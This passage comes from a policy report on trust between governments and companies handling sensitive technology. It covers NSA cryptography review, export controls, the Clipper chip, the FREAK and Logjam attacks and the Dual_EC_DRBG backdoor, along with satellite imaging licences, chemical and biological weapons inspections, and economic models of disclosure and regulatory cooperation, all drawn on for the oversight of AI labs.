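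In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers from his home address, warning that papers at a forthcoming conference might break export law. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It withdrew the order about two months later, after protests.

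NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, first drafted a law that would have let a government board restrict cryptographic work for up to five years, but Congress showed no interest. Inman then met with faculty at Berkeley. By NSA's account, they made no progress for an hour, until a vice-chancellor asked the professors what they would do if Inman were telling the truth.

The discussions that followed led to a study group of academics, university administrators and NSA's lawyer, which proposed a voluntary scheme in 1981. Authors would send a paper to NSA and to a journal at the same time. NSA could ask for changes and would explain them as far as it could. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, only two chosen by NSA, and were free to ignore the committee's advice. Davida, who was in the group, dissented because he feared a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

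By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. The National Research Council found in 1996 that NSA had asked for only a few changes over the years, with no apparent lasting effect on research. Distrust therefore led to none of the three outcomes in this case, except perhaps short delays.

Wallerstein pointed out how favourable the conditions were. A few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and NSA understood the subject as well as they did. Even so, the agency feared that its reviewers might miss a major discovery, as they already had with RSA, a cipher that lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. They had read the grant application that led to RSA and returned it without comment because its wording was so general.

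### Export rules and the Clipper chip

NSA had more success with export controls, which the US government later applied to AI models in 2026. The law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed individual licences to sell them abroad. NSA advised on whether to grant these licences. In 1992 NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

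Diffie and Landau wrote in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002) that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. They explained that NSA wanted to limit even encryption that weak because an intelligence agency has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Weak encryption on a few per cent of the world's messages would therefore have been a serious obstacle.

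The export controls also weakened security inside the United States, where they did not apply. A typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad. Producing a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive and would have shown foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls and worked for such a company, Sun Microsystems, but the National Research Council also found that export policy was holding back strong encryption at home. This weaker safety practice affected millions of people whom NSA had no interest in watching.

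In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials feared that such telephones would defeat wiretaps, so in April 1993 the White House proposed that manufacturers use the Clipper chip instead. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the telephone transmitted the key for that call in a form that only the chip's permanent key could unlock. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the permanent key and decrypt the call.

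The chip's cipher was secret, but the government let five outside cryptographers examine it, including Tuchman from the DES project, and they found no weakness. Their report did little to help Clipper, because most critics objected to the government holding the keys. Nearly all the written comments NIST received opposed the plan, but the agency adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and AT&T put the chip in its telephone. That year an AT&T researcher, Matt Blaze, found a way to use Clipper's encryption while sending investigators a useless key.

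Telephones with the Clipper chip sold poorly. Distrust of the government is a likely reason, but the phones also cost more than $1,000 each, and a call was secure only if both people had one.

### Why the government gave way

The National Research Council's panel concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended that companies be free to export DES, even though many of its 16 members had worked for the government and 13 received security clearances for the study. The administration resisted, and in 1998 it persuaded its partners in an international export agreement to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, expecting them to restrict anything stronger. Then reports about ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, led many Europeans to believe that Americans were spying on their companies, and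 European governments now wanted strong encryption for their own protection.

By September 1999, five House committees had passed a bill to loosen American export rules on encryption. That month, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length. NSA agreed to the change. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) notes that the agency had supported looser rules in the late 1990s. Foreign competition and the growth of online commerce had made the controls costly. The controls were also achieving less, because programmers abroad could add encryption to American open-source software themselves.

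Diffie and Landau accepted that export controls had prevented the widespread use of encryption for about 40 of the controls' 50 years. The value of the intelligence the NSA collected as a result is still mostly secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the damage to security.

### FREAK and Logjam

Some of that damage appeared 15 years after the rules changed. Browsers and websites use a protocol called TLS to agree on an encryption method for secure connections. To comply with the export rules, the engineers who designed TLS included deliberately weak methods, such as RSA with 512-bit keys. (RSA needs longer keys than DES because an attacker breaks it by factoring a large number, which is much faster than trying every key.) The first version of TLS came out in 1999, and many servers still accepted the weak methods in 2015.

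In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary RSA encryption. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for an export-grade key.
2. The server still supports export-grade keys, so it sends one.
3. The browser has a bug that makes it accept the weak key, even though it did not ask for one.
4. The attacker, who has already factored the key, can read and alter the traffic. Factoring it in advance is possible because many servers keep using the same weak key until they restart.

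The FREAK bug, described in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), affected Apple's software and the widely used OpenSSL library. Security Innovation's *FREAK Encryption Vulnerability Exposes Secure Communications* (2015) reported that a University of Michigan survey of 14 million encrypted websites found about a third vulnerable. Among popular sites the share was about 10%, according to Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable, and Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) put the cost of cracking its key at about $100.

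Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) presented Logjam, an attack that does not need a bug in the browser. It targets Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to create a shared secret using a large prime number. The attacker again asks the server for the export-grade version, which uses a 512-bit prime. The server's digital signature covers the prime but not the name of the method, so the browser cannot tell that the attacker changed the request.

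Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, and thousands of servers used the same few primes. After about a week of computing on the most common one, the researchers could break an individual connection in around a minute. About 80% of the servers that still allowed export-grade Diffie-Hellman used that prime. Heninger reported that this attack, Logjam, affected 8% of popular sites, and that a third attack on export-era encryption, DROWN, affected 25% in March 2016.

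No large theft or surveillance operation using FREAK or Logjam has come to light. An attacker had to control part of the network between a user and a website, which is easier for an intelligence service than for an ordinary criminal. Engineers share the blame with the export rules because they could have removed the weak methods at any time after 2000, but they had added them only because of the rules.

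### Dual_EC_DRBG and trust in US standards

Encryption software needs keys that nobody can guess, so it creates them with a random number generator. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that NSA had promoted. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and NSA did not show how it had chosen them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever picked the points could have kept a secret number connecting them. Anyone with that number could use about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict everything it produced afterwards, including keys.

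In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate back door in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator and dropped it from its recommendations the following year. Reuters also reported that NSA had paid RSA, the company in the 1992 export agreement, $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in an RSA product. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software.

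People other than NSA could use the back door. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised changes in its firewall software. Outside researchers worked out that intruders had replaced one of the points in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG with their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

The affair also made experts less willing to follow good advice from NSA. The agency had recommended moving from older forms of Diffie-Hellman to ones based on elliptic curves, which are not known to be vulnerable to the shortcut behind Logjam. But Freedom to Tinker (2015) reported that security experts hesitated to trust NSA's recommendations after its apparent attempts to plant back doors. In 2018 an international standards body rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from several allied countries objected. Nobody had found a back door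 in either cipher, but NSA's reluctance to explain its design choices also gave the experts a technical reason for doubt.

NIST has done better when it let outsiders see how it made decisions. It chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, the successor to DES, through a public competition that a Belgian team won in 2000, and governments and companies worldwide still use the standard.

### Licences for satellite pictures

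A 1992 law required American companies to get a licence before operating a private imaging satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and consults the defence, foreign policy and intelligence agencies. For many years licences limited how detailed the pictures on sale could be. They also let the government order a company to stop taking or distributing pictures during a crisis, a power known as shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency paid about $2 million a month for exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the country instead of using shutter control. This kept the pictures from other buyers without depriving the company of income.

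The limits delayed some products by years. The GeoEye-1 satellite, launched in 2008, could take pictures at a resolution of 0.41 metres, meaning that each pixel covered a square of ground 0.41 metres wide. Its owner had to reduce them to 0.5 metres for commercial customers, while the US government received the full detail. In June 2014 the Commerce Department let DigitalGlobe, which by then owned the satellite, sell its sharpest pictures immediately. It also approved sales at up to 0.25 metres, starting six months after the company's next satellite entered service, according to Via Satellite's *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering* (2014). Reuters reported that the decision could bring in $400 million in additional business. The public had waited nearly six years for GeoEye-1's full detail, in what would be called a staged release if it were an AI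 model.

Companies also waited for the licences themselves. NOAA's advisory committee was already discussing delays in January 2003 (ACCRES, 2003). By law, NOAA had 120 days to decide on an application. SpaceNews reported that in 2015 the agency took 210 days on average and met the deadline for only one of 15 applications. DigitalGlobe applied in 2013 to sell a type of infrared image and was still waiting in September 2016. Some companies received a refusal with little or no explanation.

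Part of the delay came from a heavier workload, since NOAA issued 26 licences between 1996 and 2010 and 75 in the next five years. But the average wait fell to 91 days in 2017, even though NOAA handled slightly more applications than in 2015. Officials partly credited a new agreement among the departments on how to conduct reviews. Unless the later applications were much easier, this suggests that much of the earlier waiting had not made anyone safer.

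### Radar satellites and lost business

The Pentagon had good reasons for caution. Breaking Defense's *Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats* (2020) reported that the Pentagon worried most about cameras that photograph other satellites and radar that can track targets on the ground. Radar works at night and through cloud, when troops might otherwise expect to be hidden. NOAA accepted that the limits had largely protected national security when American companies were often the only source of such images.

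The drawbacks of licensing are clearest for radar. Representative Brian Babin said at a 2016 hearing that several American companies planned radar satellites in the 1990s but gave up after struggling to get licences, and that companies in Canada and Germany went on to dominate the market (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Commercial Remote Sensing*, 2017). If he was right about the cause, licensing problems led to a long period of non-deployment. No American company had an operational commercial radar satellite in orbit until Capella Space launched one in 2020.

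But Babin and most of the witnesses wanted lighter regulation, and they relied more on examples than on sales figures. The Canadian and German governments had also paid for much of their countries' early radar satellites, which would have given Canadian and German companies an advantage under any American rules. The American imaging industry as a whole grew quickly, with NOAA issuing well over 100 licences between 2006 and 2020.

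### Is it already available elsewhere?

In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies complained that almost all satellites would count as high-risk. The final version, NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), instead sorted satellites by whether competitors already offered comparable data.

| Who else offers similar pictures? | What the US government can require |
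|---|---|
| A source outside US control, such as a foreign company | Only the minimum conditions, mostly those set by law |
| Only other American companies | Compliance with shutter control, and the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| Nobody | The same, plus temporary restrictions, normally for no more than three years |

NOAA reasoned that a restriction protects nobody if a customer can buy the same picture abroad. American radar companies, for example, could not sell pictures sharper than 0.5 metres, while foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. The temporary restrictions give the armed forces time to adapt to a new capability before others copy it. The rule, which was still in force in August 2026, also halved the time limit for reviews to 60 days.

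This test of foreign availability requires less trust than an assessment of risk, because a company cannot check a secret judgment that its pictures would endanger soldiers, but both the company and the government can see what a foreign competitor sells. Congress had already recommended in 1969 that officials consider foreign availability when they licensed exports. The government still restricted DES, even though people abroad were already using it widely by the early 1990s.

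The test also has a serious weakness in its assumption that another supplier adds no harm. A second source can make pictures cheaper and more frequent, or serve buyers whom the first turned away. If every country adopted the test, the least cautious seller would determine what all of them allowed.

A restriction tied to what foreign competitors sell also requires someone to keep checking the market. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign commercial sources. NOAA kept that limit at 2 metres until 2020, although a French satellite had been supplying pictures at about half a metre since 2012.

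## Chemical and biological weapons inspection, 1988–2001

Negotiators of the chemical and biological weapons treaties wanted companies to let foreign inspectors into their factories to check that nobody was making weapons there. With encryption and satellite pictures, by contrast, worried officials mostly tried to limit what companies could sell. Chemical manufacturers feared for their trade secrets but helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Drug and biotechnology firms had similar fears about an inspection plan for biological weapons, and the US government rejected that plan in 2001.

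### How the chemical industry joined the negotiations

Inspectors need to see civilian factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be converted into mustard agent in a single step (U.S. Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1993).

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against ratifying the 1925 treaty that banned its use. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War convinced them that military work could badly damage their reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose, and they wanted to influence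 the rules while diplomats were still writing them.

After a conference in Canberra in September 1989, an international industry group met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. In June 1991 the trade associations asked for more inspections than the draft treaty contained. They proposed random visits to all plants that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients, provided that the procedures protected legitimate business. The draft covered mainly plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries, so a broader system would spread the burden of inspection to competitors elsewhere. The negotiators expanded the coverage, but by less than the industry wanted. The US government had liked the industry's proposal at first, but then realised that it would open sensitive military sites to routine inspection.

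### What the trial inspections tested

By 1993 governments had run more than 200 trial inspections at their own factories and military sites. The United States held seven, two of them only simulations. The host company spent about 100 staff hours and $10,000 preparing for the first, in February 1989. At the second, in Baltimore, the company kept sensitive drawings in a locked container at the plant, so that inspectors could consult them on later visits without taking them away.

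The third American trial, at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in September 1990, included a test of industrial spying. A Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant joined the inspectors with orders to collect as many trade secrets as possible. The engineer learned enough from looking at the equipment and reading records to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because the engineer spied for two and a half days, had no other duties, and worked under looser supervision than the rest of the team. But in 1997 the National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* cited the American trials as a sign that companies would lose confidential information.

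Spain's trial went more smoothly, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Report on a National Trial Inspection in the Civil Chemical Industry* (1991). Inspectors spent three days at a plant that made ingredients for plastics, and the company refused them only the computer database of its production processes. An accountant on the team compared purchases, output and sales and found that they matched. Company staff took samples wherever the inspectors asked and analysed them while the inspectors watched. The team was satisfied, but warned that real inspections would often need sampling and analysis independent of the plant's staff and equipment. The trial showed that an honest company could prove its honesty with little burden, but it did not test whether inspectors would catch a company that was cheating, because nobody at the plant was trying to hide anything.

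Governments had secrets to protect too. A British minister told Parliament that Britain had run six practice inspections at government sites over two years (Hansard, 1990). *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reported that four British trials at military facilities had tested "random selective access", in which inspectors choose a limited number of buildings or rooms to enter. The host cannot predict the choice, so it has no safe place to hide a weapon, but most of the site stays closed. Britain concluded that inspectors could effectively check even a nuclear weapons store this way without learning its secrets. The final treaty includes the technique.

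### How a chemical inspection works

Companies that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals must declare them every year. Their governments pass the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs the inspectors. The treaty sorts the chemicals into three schedules.

| Type of chemical | Example | Notice of a routine inspection | Maximum length |
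|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their immediate ingredients, with little or no civilian use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 24 hours | Agreed for each site |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant usually goes like this:

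1. A team of roughly six to ten inspectors arrives, and the plant's staff brief them. A written agreement already lists the areas and records they may see and the places where they may take samples.
2. The inspectors look at the equipment. Weapons production usually calls for corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment, but a government that did not mind endangering workers could use ordinary reactors and replace them as they corroded.
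3. They compare the raw materials the plant bought with the products it made and shipped. A large gap might mean that someone has diverted chemicals.
4. They have samples taken from the production line, the waste or even the walls, where instruments can detect tiny traces of a weapon. The company can ask for the analysis to take place on site and to reveal only whether chemicals covered by the treaty are present.
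5. They raise any remaining doubts with the plant's managers and give them the preliminary findings.

The company can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which lets inspectors answer the agreed question without seeing everything. If a process depends on a secret catalyst, the managers can offer samples of the reactor's inputs and outputs, but not of the mixture that contains the catalyst. They can also cover equipment, switch off computers or put tape over a gauge. In return, they must find another way to settle the inspectors' doubts. Greco noted in 1991 that negotiators had not decided who would make the final decision in a disagreement. The final treaty lets a host withhold something during a challenge inspection, but the inspectors report how much access they received.

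A member government can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another country, even if the site is undeclared. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and the host must grant some access within about five days. The chemical industry wanted many routine inspections partly to make challenges unnecessary, since a challenge amounts to an accusation. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

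The confidentiality rules restrict who can see information from inspections and what they can do with it. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance. OPCW staff see confidential files only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The OPCW's head can lift the legal immunity of an inspector who leaks information. A company that lost a secret would still have trouble getting compensation, because it could not sue the OPCW and might learn of the theft only when a foreign rival began selling a cheap copy. But the Office of Technology Assessment found an encouraging precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had visited civilian nuclear plants for decades without any country or operator complaining that the inspectors had given away trade secrets.

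American politicians were more suspicious of the inspectors than the chemical industry was. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. Congress later let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Both decisions made cheating easier to hide. Inspectors did not reach American chemical companies until May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law and the Commerce Department then took more than a year to write the regulations.

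### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its germ weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products while secretly developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992. Experts dispute some of Alibek's claims, but not the programme's existence or large size.

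Other governments had one strong clue. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. The convention allowed governments to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

Western governments learned what Biopreparat was doing when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that strongly suggested weapons work, but their hosts denied doing any and kept them out of some areas. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the weapons programme had existed.

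The convention's members had therefore missed an enormous violation for about 15 years. The 1991 visits also showed that inspectors could tour a biological weapons laboratory and leave with strong suspicions but no proof.

### The biological protocol

In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked experts whether verification was possible. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identified 21 potential measures, and formal negotiations on an inspection protocol began in 1995. The draft had three main parts: companies and laboratories would declare their most relevant facilities each year, inspectors would visit some of those facilities without any allegation of wrongdoing, and governments could request an investigation if they suspected a violation. An investigation would need a vote to go ahead, unlike a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention,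 which proceeds unless a vote stops it.

Drug companies accepted parts of the plan. In August 2000, members of their American trade association, PhRMA, wrote a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the protocol. The paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), reported that both groups accepted declarations and investigations but disagreed about visits that involved no accusation. The scientists considered these visits essential, while the industry thought they put confidential information and companies' reputations at too much risk. A single strain of bacteria can represent a large share of a company's investment, and a US law of 1999 stated that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Both groups agreed that the managers of each site, not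 government officials, should decide what inspectors could see.

Britain and several other governments held practice visits at vaccine and drug plants during the 1990s. They generally reported that visitors could check a declaration without learning commercial secrets. These results may have been too favourable, because most of the governments wanted a protocol and the plants had agreed to take part. American companies had less experience with such visits. The 1999 law called for trial visits in the United States, but industry experts were still drawing up detailed plans for such trials in 2004, when the think tank CSIS (2004) brought together more than a dozen of these experts.

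When negotiators met in July 2001 to finish the protocol, most were ready to work from the chairman's compromise text. Pearson, Dando and Sims counted statements of support on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States would not accept the text "even with changes". *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reported that the United States also rejected further efforts to negotiate a protocol of this kind. The State Department (2001) explained that the protocol would add "nothing new to our verification capabilities" and would put American interests at significant risk.

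Two weeks earlier James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had told a House subcommittee that an imperfect protocol would still make the country safer, according to the record accompanying Mahley's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). In December the United States proposed ending the negotiations, and the convention's review conference broke up without a final declaration, according to Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. The convention still had no inspection system in 2025.

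### Why the results differed

The chemical industry's experts shaped the rules on plant inspections years before the chemical treaty was finished, and the industry's support made the treaty easier to ratify. But Klotz and colleagues noted that the biological draft contained almost the same managed access rules, so drug companies could have had the protections that chemical companies had negotiated. PhRMA had supported the chemical treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Its members were evidently willing to accept international inspectors in principle, so something about biology must have changed their minds.

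One likely reason is the value of the secrets. A visitor who leaves with a few cells of a valuable strain can grow as much of it as a competitor needs, while someone who sees a chemical plant's pipes and gauges still has to build a plant.

Inspectors were also less likely to catch a violator making biological weapons than one making chemical weapons. An army needs tonnes of chemical agent, and making it uses up ingredients that auditors can count. A biological weapons maker can start from a tiny sample, grow it in the same tanks that make vaccines, and then sterilise the tanks. UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, yet when they visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ weapons factory, in 1991, they could not disprove the claim that it made animal feed. They made their case in 1995 from suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes more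 bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. Checking records can therefore help expose a biological weapons programme, but in Iraq it took four years, in a defeated country that had little power to refuse inspection.

Together, these two reasons do not fully explain the American decision. If the industry's objections had been decisive, the United States could have demanded the removal of the disputed visits and kept the declarations and investigations, which PhRMA accepted. Instead, it refused to consider any changes. The government's own concerns must have mattered a great deal, including its doubts about whether verification could work and its wish to protect military secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily terrorists could do the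 same. Nobody has shown that these projects caused the rejection, but they gave officials a reason unrelated to drug companies to dislike visits.

The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it, because some governments were holding out for looser export controls on biological equipment and could have blocked agreement. Pearson and colleagues blamed Washington and, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), called its assessments illogical. They were right that a system can deter some cheating without catching all of it, which is also true of the chemical treaty. Their argument is weaker if, as American officials believed, the protocol would have caught hardly anyone.

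### What carries over to software

Several of the chemical treaty's methods would work for AI. A lab and an evaluator can agree in advance on the exact question, such as whether a model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The evaluator can run the test on the lab's computers, leave sensitive records there, and report only the answer. Labs could also repeat Monsanto's experiment by asking someone on a trial inspection to steal as much information as possible. This would give both sides better evidence about the risk than arguing would.

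Other methods depend on the physical nature of chemicals. A factory cannot move during 48 hours' notice, and its walls may keep traces of what it made, whereas a lab can copy a model to another data centre or delete its records within hours. Inspectors can also compare the chemicals entering a plant with those leaving it. Copying software uses up almost nothing, so the nearest equivalent is to measure the chips and electricity a lab used for training, one of several technical checks researchers have proposed since 2020. The treaty's schedules also list chemicals with fixed formulas, but a model's dangerous abilities may appear only after someone gives it new tools or trains it further.

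An AI lab's most valuable secret is its model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Weights are more like a drug company's strain than a chemical company's process, because a thief can copy the file and use it immediately. Labs therefore have good reason to be as protective as the drug companies were. However, an evaluator can test a model at length without holding a copy of its weights.

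Chemical inspections could also be spread across more than 25,000 plants worldwide, so each plant could expect few visits. Only a handful of AI labs train frontier models, so each would face inspectors constantly, and the same few inspectors would learn the secrets of direct competitors.

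## Models and field studies of regulators and firms, 1981–2019

Chemical companies let inspectors in while drug companies tried to keep them out, but a few such cases cannot show how strongly fear of misuse affects what a firm reveals. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of firms and states that must decide how open to be. Other researchers have studied regulators and firms directly, at Australian mines, Vietnamese factories, Californian workplaces and the US drug regulator, but none of them studied an AI company.

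### Why some firms stay silent

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, in theory, every company that knows how good its product is and can prove it to buyers will disclose what it knows, even if the product is poor. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, lists the conditions for this result: the company always has the information, buyers know that it does, and disclosing costs nothing.

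Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay what they think a product is worth. If every company kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would gain by proving its quality. Buyers would then infer that the silent companies lie between 0 and 0.5, and value them at 0.25. Companies above 0.25 would now prove their quality too, lowering the value of the rest to 0.125, and so on until only the worst company had nothing to gain. Buyers therefore assume that a silent company has the lowest possible quality.

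Real companies keep plenty of things to themselves. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, offered an explanation by adding a cost of disclosure, c. As *Disclosure models* explains, a company in this version may stay silent, but anything it does disclose must be true. Verrecchia assumed that values follow a bell curve, but an even spread makes the arithmetic easier. Let q be the quality of a company that gains equally from speaking and staying silent. If it speaks, it gets q − c. If it stays silent, buyers value it at the average of all the companies between 0 and q, which is q/2. So

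q − c = q/2, which gives q = 2c

Companies with quality below 2c stay silent. If c is 0.2, 40% of companies stay silent, and buyers value each of these at 0.2. If c is 0.5 or more, no company discloses anything.

This cost includes the work of preparing evidence and, for a company that distrusts the recipient, the harm it expects from misuse. If the work costs 0.05 and the expected misuse 0.15, removing the fear of misuse would cut the silent share from 40% to 10%. This is true whether or not the fear is justified, because the company acts on what it expects.

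The cost of disclosure can also delay it. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a presentation on the model, Zhu noted that the cost may shrink over time, for example as a secret loses its value to competitors. A company that would not disclose today may then do so next year. Zhu added that a manager may also withhold bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it.

A company can stay silent even more safely when outsiders are unsure whether it has anything to disclose, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose officials think there is a 75% chance that a lab has run a particular safety test, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even if disclosure is free, a lab that ran the test and scored below one third will say nothing. Officials will assign every silent lab an expected score of one third, because they cannot tell labs hiding a bad score from those that have no score. If every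 lab had to run the test, a silent lab could no longer pass for an untested one. Such a rule would also help with a problem that Charnock and colleagues raised, which is that pressure to publish may discourage a lab from looking for flaws.

Verrecchia's assumption that disclosure costs every company the same amount is doubtful for AI. If labs mainly fear that rivals will copy them, the lab with the best methods has the most to lose from disclosure and may therefore stay silent. An official who took that silence as a sign of bad news would be wrong, and the mistake would give the lab slightly more reason to distrust the government.

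### When cooperation pays

A regulator and a large firm usually deal with each other repeatedly. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) examines when a purely selfish firm would comply with a regulator that can be flexible or strict. A flexible regulator overlooks trivial violations and accepts cheaper ways of reaching the same goal, while a strict one enforces every rule exactly as written. The table shows the four possible results for the firm, first with simple invented payoffs and then with the annual costs in a pollution example from Scholz.

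| What happens | Letter | Payoff to the firm | Cost to the firm in the pollution example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm evades and the regulator is flexible | T (temptation) | 5 | $1 million |
| The firm complies and the regulator is flexible | R (reward) | 3 | $2 million |
| The firm evades and the regulator is strict | P (punishment) | 1 | $3 million |
| The firm complies and the regulator is strict | S (sucker's payoff) | 0 | $4 million |

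If a regulator and a firm meet only once, the firm does better by evading the rules, whether the regulator is strict or flexible. This changes if they meet repeatedly and the regulator follows a strategy called tit for tat. The regulator starts out flexible, becomes strict in the round after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again as soon as the firm complies.

Let w be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with the present one, from 0 to 1. A firm that always complies earns R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A firm that always evades earns T once and P in every later round, a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good if

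w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that cares at least half as much about the next round as about the current one will not evade every time.

The firm might still evade every other time, getting T in one round and S in the next. At w = 0.5 this is worth about 6.7 in total, against 6 for steady compliance. For alternating to be no better than steady compliance, w must also be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already proved that when w meets both conditions, no strategy does better against tit for tat than steady cooperation, and Scholz applied this result to firms.

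The weight w combines how much the firm discounts future money with how likely it thinks another round is. If a lab values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's and sees a 70% chance that the agency will still exist and follow the same policy, its w is 0.63, just too low for cooperation. The mere prospect of a change of government can therefore end cooperation early. Slow detection also weakens cooperation. Scholz gave the example of a firm with a w of 0.8 per year. If the regulator needs two years to find out what the firm did, the weight on the next round drops to 0.64, which would also be too low with these payoffs.

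The pollution example draws on two disputes that Scholz investigated in California. In one district, a company and an agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have. Scholz put the reduction at 100 tons a year and the cost at about $2 million. In the other district, a company fought a similar rule in court, installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. Emissions fell by at most 75 tons, and the company probably spent more than $3 million a year. The other two figures in the table's last column are hypothetical. With these costs, cooperation requires a w of only 0.5, and Scholz estimated that an average industrial company of the time had a w of about 0.8.

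Cooperation collapses if the regulator's behaviour stops depending on the firm's. An agency may be flexible with every firm because it values the industry's political support more than compliance. A firm then always does better by evading. Scholz described this as a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. An agency may also crack down on every firm, which Scholz thought likely after a well-publicised disaster. A firm then gets S if it complies and P if it evades, so it again does better by evading.

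### When inspection reveals too much

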